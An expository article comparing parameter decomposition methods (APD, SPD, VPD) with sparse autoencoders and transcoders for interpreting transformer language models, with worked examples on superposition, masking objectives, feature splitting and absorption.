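# Parameter components compared with sparse autoencoder features and transcoders

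## Two ways of breaking a neural network into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training produces without labels. To explain what the weights do, researchers first have to break the network into parts they can examine one at a time. Single neurons are obvious candidates, but they make poor parts because they often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

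Researchers have since looked for better parts in two places: the network's activations and its weights. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network produces at each step of processing a given text. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders look for parts there. Weights stay fixed whatever the text, and methods that look for parts in them are called parameter decomposition. Both approaches aim at a list of parts with one job each, but it isn't obvious that the two lists should match.

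### What a transformer layer does

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

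Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. An MLP layer handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get the values of its neurons, which usually number about four times the stream's dimensions. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to those values and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get its output. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding them. MLP layers became a main target of later methods.

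A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, measures how far $x$ points in one direction (reading) and outputs a second direction in proportion (writing). Suppose one direction in the residual stream stands for "Paris" and another for "France". A rank-one matrix that reads "Paris" and writes "France" can turn three units of "Paris" into three units of "France", and it returns zero for any vector at right angles to "Paris". A layer containing such a matrix would help a model complete the sentence "Paris is the capital of". Any matrix of higher rank is a sum of rank-one matrices.

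Concepts are easy to separate when their directions are all at right angles to one another. But a space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand such directions, and many more concepts than that are useful to a language model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features, meaning separate properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

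This packing of more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference because the directions overlap, so a layer that reads "Paris" also picks up traces of features with nearby directions. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, because two rarely active features are seldom active together. A space with many dimensions also has far more room than the pentagon suggests, since the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tightens the definition by also requiring that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

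If trained language models store information this way, neither their neurons nor the axes of the residual stream will line up with the features, so researchers need another way to find the features' directions. There is also no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

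### Parts found in the activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on activations from one place in a model. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each entry in the list is a latent. A latent's encoder direction determines how strongly it fires on a given vector, and its decoder direction is what it contributes to the rebuilt vector when it fires. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises latent activity, so the SAE represents each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary.

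The technique descends from decades of work on sparse coding (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Two papers in the autumn of 2023 brought it to wide attention as a tool for language models. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it mainly to the residual stream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In October, Bricken and colleagues applied it to the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries with up to 256 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. They wanted more latents than neurons because the superposition hypothesis predicts that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

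An SAE latent represents a property of the text at a given token. For example, Cunningham and colleagues show one that fires on apostrophes. In the Paris case, an SAE trained on the residual stream before the layer might have a "Paris" latent, and another trained on the residual stream after the layer might have a "France" latent. Neither SAE has a part that represents how the layer gets from "Paris" to "France".

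Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, try to capture what an MLP layer computes. An SAE latent before the layer connects to one after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so researchers can measure the connection on a particular text but can't describe it in general. In the paper's example, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one input. That measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

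A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer. It is trained to produce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again using many latents of which only a few fire. For the Paris layer, it could learn one latent with an encoder direction that detects "Paris" and a decoder direction that writes "France". A transcoder latent therefore represents something closer to a rule of the form "when this is present in the input, add that to the output". Researchers can also calculate from the weights how strongly a latent in one layer feeds a latent in a later one, and that strength is the same for every text.

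In a deeper model, several MLP layers in a row might each add a little more "France" once "Paris" has appeared. Per-layer transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, would then need a latent in every one of those layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single latent could account for what all those layers add. They replaced a model's MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder, left the attention layers unchanged, and traced which latents influenced which others on a given prompt. A crosscoder, a related design, is a single dictionary trained on the activations of several layers at once.

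### The complaints

Each of these methods uses a second, simpler network to study the original. Findings about the second network apply to the original only to the extent that the two agree, and by the end of 2024 researchers had documented several ways in which the latents could be misleading.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64 text, which encodes binary data as letters and digits, became three when they made the dictionary eight times larger.

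Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent already covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent for words starting with S that did not fire on "short", because the latent for "short" already supplied the "starts with S" direction along with its own.

Reconstruction error is the part of an activation vector, or of an MLP layer's output, that the latents do not reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues call its unexplained contents "dark matter". In their diagrams, the error appears as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs.

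Bricken and colleagues thought splitting was fairly benign, because a small dictionary might summarise a finer set of true features and a larger one would add detail. Chanin and colleagues also find split latents easy enough to work with, but they consider absorption a real obstacle. Someone who has seen a "capital cities" latent fire on Rome, Tokyo and Cairo has no warning that it won't fire on Paris.

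Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training texts might still compute its outputs differently from the original network, and so might go wrong on unfamiliar text. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for matching the network's computation as well as its outputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this concern central to their case for a different approach. They argue that because a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, explanations based on it are hard to relate to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing.

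### Parts found in the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed treating all of a network's weights as one long vector and splitting it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to the original. There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method needs a test for choosing one. The paper's criteria were that the components should be faithful to the original weights, that only a few should be used on any input, and that each should be simple. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) spell out the test as four aims.

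Parameter components must sum to the network's actual weights, so changing one means changing others to keep the total the same. A transcoder has no such constraint and can gain a new latent whenever that helps it fit the activations more sparsely.

As few components as possible should matter to the output on any given input. The component that links "Paris" to "France" matters for "Paris is the capital of" but shouldn't matter for a line of Python code. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of its 2026 work, uses the same fact about Paris as an example of knowledge that one should be able to remove from the weights whenever a prompt doesn't require it.

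The components that don't matter on an input must also be removable in any combination, wholly or in part. For example, one component might write "France" to the residual stream on every input while another writes its exact opposite. Deleting both changes nothing, so the pair would pass a test that removed all the unneeded components together. Deleting only the second would leave "France" in the residual stream. Requiring that components be removable in any combination rules out such pairs, and Bushnaq and colleagues associate this part of the definition with mechanistic faithfulness.

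Finally, each component should be simple, meaning it should involve as little of the network's machinery as possible. A simple component can still be spread across the network. Braun and colleagues argue that if a network stored the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers, a single vector in weight space would still implement it.

The scheme depends on the assumption that networks don't use all of their machinery on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted and say that a network without such modularity couldn't be decomposed. They also allow that someone might doubt whether a real language model has "true" mechanisms. Bricken and colleagues had been similarly agnostic about whether features are what models consist of or a convenient description after the fact.

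In the Paris case, the part that parameter decomposition would find depends on how the network stores the fact. If the network keeps a separate entry for each city, the part is the portion of the weights that reads "Paris" and writes "France", which looks a lot like the transcoder's latent. But the network might instead use one shared operation that takes any capital to its country. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) treats relations such as "is the capital of" this way, as one matrix applied to the subject's vector, plus a constant offset. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the finding that this approximation works well. If the network does use one shared operation, parameter decomposition should return it as a single component, used for Paris, Rome and Cairo, while a transcoder could still learn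 a separate latent for each city. Braun and colleagues accordingly describe a component as a step in the network's algorithm rather than a representation of some property of the input.

### From toy networks to a language model

The original method from January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), was practical only for toy networks. Each component used as much memory as the entire network. APD also relied on gradients, which only roughly estimate how much a component matters, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components would be active at a time.

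*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the full-sized components with subcomponents. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, so it reads one direction and writes one direction, which makes it simple by construction. Researchers then have to group subcomponents to recover anything larger. A real MLP layer has two weight matrices, so even the separate entry for Paris would be split into at least two subcomponents, one that reads "Paris" and drives some neurons, and one that reads those neurons and writes "France". A shared map from capitals to countries would be split into many subcomponents.

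Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) trains small auxiliary networks, instead of using gradients, to predict the causal importance of each subcomponent. Causal importance is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the model's output depends on the subcomponent at a given token. SPD then shrinks the subcomponents it predicts are unimportant by random amounts and checks whether the output stays about the same.

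Randomly chosen removals can miss a damaging combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, searches for the removals that do the most harm and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. It also gives each weight matrix a Delta-component, equal to the matrix minus the sum of its learned subcomponents, so that all the parts add up exactly to the matrix. With VPD the group decomposed a complete language model for the first time, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, so the activation methods have been used far more on large networks.

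### What the evidence has to settle

Researchers have now applied both approaches to some of the same networks, so their findings can be compared. A transcoder latent for "Paris, therefore France" might correspond to one subcomponent or a group of them, or the two methods might divide the layer differently. Parameter decomposition should resist splitting and absorption if its definitions work as its proponents expect, but this has to be true of trained decompositions of real language models as well as ideal ones. How much of the network each method leaves out also matters, because a Delta-component can hide unexplained computation, just as reconstruction error can. The inventors of parameter decomposition produced most of its results, so tests by other groups, on larger models and at matched accuracy, are important.

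*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a form of parameter decomposition, with the encoder directions as the read vectors and the decoder directions as the write vectors. If that view is right, the two approaches differ only in which constraints the parts should satisfy, and a method could combine elements of both.

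## Transcoder latents and weight subcomponents in the same equation

A transcoder replaces a layer and a parameter decomposition rewrites one, but both get their output by adding up vectors, and the two sums look much alike. Let $x$ be the vector that enters an MLP layer at some token. A transcoder latent $c$ has an encoder direction $e_c$, a decoder direction $d_c$, and a bias $b_c$, a number that sets how well $x$ must match the encoder before the latent fires. Apart from a final constant vector, the transcoder's output is

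$$T(x) = \sum_c \mathrm{ReLU}(e_c \cdot x + b_c)\, d_c .$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

VPD gives each weight matrix $W$ a sum of its own:

$$W'x = \sum_c m_c\,(V_c \cdot x)\,U_c + m_\Delta\,\Delta x .$$

$V_c$ and $U_c$ are the read and write vectors of subcomponent $c$, $\Delta$ is the Delta-component, and each mask $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales one part. With every mask at 1, the sum equals $Wx$ exactly for every $x$.

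The read and write vectors correspond to the encoder and decoder, but the factor between them differs. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ multiplied by 1 if $z$ is positive and by 0 if it isn't, so a transcoder latent has a switch too. But a single number, $e_c \cdot x + b_c$, determines both whether the latent is on and how strongly it writes. In VPD, $V_c \cdot x$ determines only the strength, and a separate network sets the switch.

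| | Transcoder latent | VPD subcomponent |
|---|---|---|
| Read direction | encoder $e_c$ | $V_c$ |
| Write direction | decoder $d_c$ | $U_c$ |
| Strength | $e_c \cdot x + b_c$ | $V_c \cdot x$ |
| On or off | on if the strength is positive (or among the $k$ largest) | causal importance, from a separate network |
| Sign of what it writes | positive only | positive or negative |
| What the sum has to match | the MLP layer's output | the weight matrix, and the model's final predictions |

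The row on signs means that a latent can only add its decoder direction, while a subcomponent adds $U_c$ when $V_c \cdot x$ is positive and subtracts it when $V_c \cdot x$ is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some evidence that certain subcomponents were doing two unrelated jobs, one when $V_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A transcoder would need two latents to do both jobs.

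"Off" also means different things in the two columns. A transcoder latent that is off contributes nothing, whereas a subcomponent is off at a token if removing it there would leave the model's predictions about the same. In the unmodified network, that subcomponent is still part of the weights and still writes an output proportional to $V_c \cdot x$. The output might even be large, if a later layer cancels its effect.

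### Training a transcoder

The transcoder's objective is short. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, minimise the mean squared difference between $T(x)$ and the layer's real output, with no further terms. To keep few latents on, they replace ReLU with a TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } k \text{ latents on.}$$

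The values tried for $k$ were 32, 64 and 128. An alternative is to penalise latent activity, but that requires tuning the strength of the penalty.

This objective doesn't include the layer's weights, so someone who had only a recording of the layer's input and output vectors could train the same transcoder.

While a given set of $k$ latents is on, the transcoder acts as a linear map of rank at most $k$, plus a constant. An MLP with ReLU neurons also acts linearly while the same neurons are firing, but Paulo and colleagues point out that its map has a relatively high rank. To make up for the difference, their skip transcoder adds a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that multiplies $x$ on every input. Replacing an MLP layer in a 160-million-parameter language model with a transcoder that had 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for the skip version. But the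 skip matrix is dense, and the latents don't explain the part of the layer's work that it does. VPD's Delta-component is also a dense matrix, but VPD's training treats it as removable on every input, whereas the skip matrix is always in use.

### Training VPD

VPD starts from a trained model and learns the read vectors, the write vectors, and the network that produces the causal importances together. At each training step, it runs the original model on some text and records the vector that enters each weight matrix. The importance network uses these vectors to compute the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token. The importances set limits on the masks, and VPD runs the model again with the masked matrices in place of the originals. It then compares the new next-token predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between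 two probability distributions.

The importance network is much larger in VPD than in the earlier method, SPD. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent a tiny network whose only input was the number $V_c \cdot x$. This gate is similar to a transcoder's because it depends only on how well the input matches the read direction. The researchers expected larger models to need something more expressive, and VPD uses a single eight-layer transformer. It takes as input the vectors entering all 24 decomposed matrices, and its attention is bidirectional, so a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on later tokens, which the language model itself can't use. The dimensions in the VPD paper imply that this network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose.

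For a plain ReLU transcoder, researchers can use the encoder and bias to work out which inputs will activate a latent. VPD encodes the corresponding rule for its subcomponents in a network much larger than the one under study, so researchers have to infer it from text examples.

Once $g_c$ is known, the mask can lie anywhere between $g_c$ and 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

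If $g_c = 1$, the mask has to be 1, so the subcomponent stays whole. If $g_c = 0.3$, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1. If $g_c = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The Delta-component always has an importance of 0, so its mask can also be anything from 0 to 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately avoid using the importances themselves as masks in the training objective, although this would be simpler. They report that training this way gives almost perfect predictions, but such predictions would not show that the decomposition had captured the model's computation, because a large importance network can pick a few convenient vectors for each piece of text. Predicting correctly is much harder when the "unneeded" subcomponents may be present in any amount.

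VPD cannot check every possible mask, so it chooses them in two ways. For the random masks, it draws each $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1. At each token, it masks only a random selection of the 24 matrices, so that training covers damage to one matrix as well as to many. For the adversarial masks, a second optimiser adjusts $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the predictions as bad as possible. Random masks alone were enough for many toy models, but in language models they produced decompositions for which an adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

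An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test, though. In a network with superposition, the many circuits that aren't in use on a given input each add a little interference, and the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An adversary could remove all the negative contributions, keep all the positive ones, and ruin the output of a good decomposition. To find systematic faults, VPD carries over one set of adversarial values from batch to batch during training, with three small updates at each step, rather than starting afresh on each text. For evaluation, it optimises a new set for each batch, shared by all the texts in that batch.

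The full objective has five terms. With the weights used for the four-layer language model, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} .$$

The terms are on very different scales, so the sizes of the coefficients say little about which matters most.

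$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ are the KL divergences under the two kinds of mask, and both are meant to encourage mechanistic faithfulness. The random term also keeps training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst masks at the expense of typical ones.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$ keeps the number of important subcomponents small. It sums $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. VPD has no equivalent of the transcoder's $k$, so the number of subcomponents in use can vary from token to token and depends on how this penalty balances against the two prediction terms.

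$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}$ discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent, which the importance penalty alone doesn't do. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, for example if they share a write direction. Suppose a merged subcomponent is important on 100 tokens in a batch, 50 for each mechanism. Splitting it in two leaves the total count at 100, so the importance penalty doesn't favor the split. The frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's count $s$ by $\log_2(1+s)$, which gives $100 \times \log_2 101 \approx 666$ for the merged version and a lower $2 \times 50 \times \log_2 51 \approx 567$ for the split version. Bushnaq and colleagues count this penalty as part of making components simple, and say they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

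$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ is the mean of the squared entries in the Delta-components. A Delta-component isn't limited to rank one, so it could hold a lot of computation. This term pushes the subcomponents to account for the weights without the Delta-components.

Another difference is that a transcoder has to match the output of one layer, while VPD has to match the model's final predictions. This difference is easy to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final predictions, and *Weights Read and Write Features* describes a version of VPD with an added loss at the matrix's own output. The more fundamental differences are in the gate, the masks and the link to the weights.

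### The transcoder as a decomposition of one matrix

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai start from a formula general enough to cover both objects. A part $c$ has a read vector $v_c$, a write vector $u_c$ and a gate $g_c$, and the parts together produce

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

as an estimate of the matrix's true output, $y = Wx$. Their general objective has three terms. One penalises the difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, another keeps the gates sparse, and the third requires the numbers behind the gates to work as SAE latents, from which a decoder can rebuild the model's activations.

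Getting a transcoder out of this takes a few substitutions. Drop the third term. Compute the gate from the same vector $x$ that the matrix receives. Use the encoder direction as the read vector and the decoder direction as the write vector, and set the gate to 1 when $e_c \cdot x$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. Each part then contributes

$$\mathbb{1}[e_c \cdot x > 0]\,(e_c \cdot x)\,d_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_c \cdot x)\,d_c ,$$

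which is a transcoder latent without its bias. The encoder has done two jobs, as gate and as read vector. In the general formula the two can come apart, so that a part could switch on when the text is about geography and then read only which city it mentions.

The derivation leaves out biases for simplicity, but they don't seem to be a serious obstacle. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a network's own biases can count as an extra column of the weight matrix. Similarly, appending a constant 1 to $x$ and $b_c$ to the encoder direction makes the bias part of the read vector.

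The transcoder objective doesn't require the parts to add up to $W$. For example, if $W$ is a single weight equal to 1, the output is $x$, and a transcoder can reproduce it perfectly with two latents. One has encoder 1 and decoder 1 and is active for positive inputs, and the other has encoder $-1$ and decoder $-1$ and is active for negative inputs. For $x = 3$ only the first is active and the output is 3, and for $x = -3$ only the second is active and the output is $-3$. But as a piece of the weight matrix, each latent contributes its encoder times its decoder, which is $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the first and $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$ for the second, so they add up to 2, twice the real weight.

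VPD's masks would reveal the mismatch. On $x = 3$ the second latent is off, so its mask could be anything from 0 to 1, and at 1 the output would be 6 instead of 3. A single subcomponent of weight 1 passes the same test because it works for both positive and negative inputs. Transcoder training doesn't test what a latent would add to the output on inputs where it is off.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tried adding two of VPD's requirements to their transcoder, one for the sum of the weights and one for random masks. They left both out after the scores mostly got worse. They didn't find a way to add adversarial masks without substantially changing the transcoder's design.

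The other limit is that the transcoder in the derivation copies a single matrix, and the comparisons in the paper use one matrix from each of three models. Ordinary transcoders copy a whole MLP layer, including its neurons and both matrices. In the model that VPD decomposed, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so one weight matrix is 3,072 by 768 and the other is 768 by 3,072. A latent of an ordinary transcoder reads 768 numbers and writes 768 numbers, so its encoder and decoder make a 768-by-768 matrix. Because its shape is different, that matrix isn't a piece of either weight matrix and can't be subtracted from one.

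The result is exact when the transcoder's target is a single linear map. In that case, transcoders and parameter decomposition belong to one family, and they differ in how they set the gate and whether they tie the parts to the weights. The result doesn't show that existing transcoders for MLP layers decompose a model's parameters.

### The nonlinearity in the middle

An MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

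where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function that the neurons apply. VPD splits $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ separately and leaves $\sigma$ alone. A transcoder discards all three and puts its own ReLU or TopK in their place.

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a strong reason to prefer parameter decomposition is that any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had. A transcoder, by contrast, has many more units than the layer it replaces, often of a different kind, so it can represent computations that the original architecture can't. Researchers who don't already have a fair idea of what form the computation takes can't tell which replacement to choose, and the wrong one may learn a different internal structure that happens to give similar outputs.

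This argument is about what transcoders could do, and finding out what trained ones do requires measurements. The mismatch also runs the other way, since a sparse transcoder cannot represent the high-rank maps that an MLP applies easily. VPD does not stay entirely within the original architecture either. Its masks change from token to token, so a masked run applies different weights at different tokens, which the original model never does. Each token's weights are valid for that architecture, but the importance network that selects them isn't part of the model. Much of the argument therefore rests on the masking tests, which are meant to check that the exact selection hardly matters.

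Keeping the original neurons also leaves them to be explained. Suppose a subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ reads "Paris" and pushes a ReLU neuron up by 2, while another subcomponent pushes the same neuron down by 3. The neuron's total is $-1$, so it outputs 0. Take away the second subcomponent and it outputs 2. Take away the first instead and it still outputs 0. Neither subcomponent has an effect of its own that one could write down without mentioning the other. The latents of a ReLU transcoder don't have this problem, because each adds its decoder direction to the output regardless of what the others do. (With TopK, a latent can still lose its place among the top $k$.)

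The difficulty arises only at some matrices. The attention query, key and value matrices and $W_{\text{in}}$ all take their input from the residual stream, so the inputs to their subcomponents are sums of earlier subcomponents' outputs, apart from a rescaling step. But a subcomponent of $W_{\text{out}}$ takes a combination of many neurons as input, and each neuron can depend on every subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$. The attention output matrix has the same difficulty because its input comes from the attention heads.

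Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs to trace how subcomponents influence one another. The strength of a connection is the later subcomponent's sensitivity to the earlier one, multiplied by the earlier one's activation and causal importance. This is an estimate based on small changes. In the Paris example, a small change to either subcomponent leaves the neuron at 0, so the graph would give both a strength of zero through that neuron, although removing one of them would switch it on. The paper describes a similar fault in attention heads whose attention is already concentrated on one token.

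Nobody can calculate the model's output from one of these graphs without going back to the model, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't yet explain the network's computation. With a transcoder, one can at least run the replacement and follow every step from input to output, though the model may not take the same steps.

VPD's penalties don't address the problem directly. They reduce the number of subcomponents needed at a token, but even a few subcomponents can interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues call this number a proxy for their goal, a short description of the whole computation. They have some reasons to expect the interactions to be manageable. If a network stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and arithmetic on months in the same MLP layer, interference between the two will cause mistakes, so training should keep them apart. The researchers also suspect that subcomponents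 that interact a great deal would have trouble passing the masking tests.

As a first check, they estimated how much each pair of $W_{\text{in}}$ subcomponents interacts, based on how far the two push on the same neurons and how often both are important and strongly active at the same token. In the first layer, most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent paired with itself. Many of the high scores came from subcomponents that a separate clustering step had already grouped together, or from a few that interact with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more interactions, and the authors think its decomposition may be partly faulty. They call the estimate crude, and it doesn't measure how much any of these interactions affects the model's predictions.

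## What the definitions imply for feature splitting and absorption

Training an SAE to use few latents encourages both splitting and absorption. VPD also penalises the number of subcomponents in use, which encourages narrow subcomponents in much the same way. If VPD resists splitting, the reason must be its other requirements, that the subcomponents add up to the network's weights and that those an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination. A few small matrices are enough to work out what these two requirements rule out.

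### A component for every data point

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids feature splitting in principle as well as in practice. Their argument in principle starts with the most extreme form of splitting, in which every data point has its own component. That component makes the network produce the right output on its data point, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Each input then needs exactly one component, and every output is correct. But this is only a lookup table of the training data, which someone could build without looking inside the network and which would be useless on a new input.

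The weight-sum requirement doesn't exclude this table. One can always add a leftover component, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of the invented components, and give it an importance of 0 on every input.

The removal requirement does exclude such a table. Take a network with a single weight equal to 1, so its output equals its input, and a table of 1,000 components, each also equal to 1. The leftover component is $1 - 1000 = -999$. Each component alone gives the right output on its assigned data point. With everything switched on, the total weight is $1000 - 999 = 1$, which is also correct. But with the 1,000 components on and the leftover off, the total is 1,000. Under random masks, the total averages 1 but is typically off by nearly 300.

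Milder splitting fails for the same reason. Suppose two subcomponents are enough to describe some mechanism, and VPD replaces them with many narrow ones, each aligned with the activations from a different piece of text. If only the one marked as important were on, the output would be fine. When the masks also turn on several others, the output vector becomes too long and points in the wrong direction.

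Bushnaq and colleagues also want the removal requirement because it lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second, a network built from both sets should produce the correct output on both. The lookup table also fails this test, because combining the components for two data points in the one-weight network doubles the output on each.

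### Three features in two dimensions

The same arithmetic also rules out some components that look sensible. Let $M$ be 5 times the identity matrix in two dimensions, so that it multiplies every vector by 5. Suppose the network uses superposition to store three features in this space, with unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees to one another. An obvious description of $M$ has three rank-one components, each of which reads one feature and writes it back five times as strong. (A rank-one matrix that reads $v$ and writes $u$ is written $uv^\top$.) But these components add up to too much:

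$$5v_1v_1^\top + 5v_2v_2^\top + 5v_3v_3^\top = 7.5\,I, \qquad M = 5\,I .$$

The only strengths that give the right total are $10/3$ each. On the input $v_1$, the first component then writes $3.33\,v_1$ instead of $5\,v_1$. The other two add the missing $1.67\,v_1$ because their directions overlap with $v_1$. Reproducing the output for any one feature therefore takes all three components, whereas a decomposition into two components at right angles would need at most two.

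Keeping the strengths at 5 and adding a leftover component of $-2.5\,I$ gives a decomposition that fails the removal requirement, as the lookup table does. On $v_1$, the first component alone gives the correct $5\,v_1$. Also switching on the other two without the leftover gives $7.5\,v_1$, and also switching on the leftover without the other two gives $2.5\,v_1$.

More dimensions don't solve the problem if the number of features grows too. When $n$ feature directions are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, full-strength components add up to $n/d$ times the matrix. If they are scaled down to sum to the matrix, each supplies only $d/n$ of its own feature's output. With 10,000 features in a residual stream of 768 dimensions, that is less than 8%. The rest comes from many small contributions by the other components. Shi and colleagues leave open whether decomposing the weights can separate this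 kind of interference from a circuit's intended connections.

A ReLU transcoder can represent the three features with one latent each. The latents have encoders $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ and decoders $5\,v_1$, $5\,v_2$ and $5\,v_3$. On the input $v_1$, the second and third encoders both return $-\tfrac12$, which ReLU replaces with zero, and the first latent writes $5\,v_1$. If two features are active together, the output is half as large as it should be, so this transcoder relies on the features being sparse.

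The example counts against parameter decomposition if the parts are supposed to be the features passing through the matrix, because three of them are missing. If the parts are supposed to be operations, "multiply everything by 5" is a complete list. A researcher can switch off one of the three transcoder latents and leave the others alone, but no change to the weights of $M$ has the same effect. Because $v_3 = -v_1 - v_2$, any matrix that multiplies $v_1$ and $v_2$ by 5 must also multiply $v_3$ by 5.

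A commenter on the LessWrong post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD raised a similar case. If a matrix rotates a space holding five features in superposition, the commenter expected the important information to lie in five rank-one maps, one per feature. The reply was that splitting the matrix by feature would be undesirable if all it does is apply one linear map to the whole space. Consistent with this, SPD did not split the matrix by feature when the SPD paper tested it on a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and passes them through an identity matrix. SPD described the identity with two subcomponents and left the others with negligible weight.

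The removal requirement concerns the network's final output, so a nonlinearity after the matrix can change the answer. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on which of the three features has a positive reading. Use the three components scaled to $10/3$, and let the input be $v_1$. Whatever masks the second and third components receive, the reading along $v_1$ lies between 3.33 and 5, and the readings along $v_2$ and $v_3$ stay negative. Each feature now needs only its own component, so the decomposition by feature meets the removal requirement. The reply on LessWrong likewise expected SPD to find many subcomponents in a matrix followed by nonlinearities that aren't always switched on.

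### Do the weights of separate mechanisms add up?

The three-vector example tests weight linearity, the assumption that the weights implementing a network's separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the whole network. This assumption is stronger than mechanistic faithfulness, at least if faithfulness means that removing any group of mechanisms from the description corresponds to some possible change in the network's weights.

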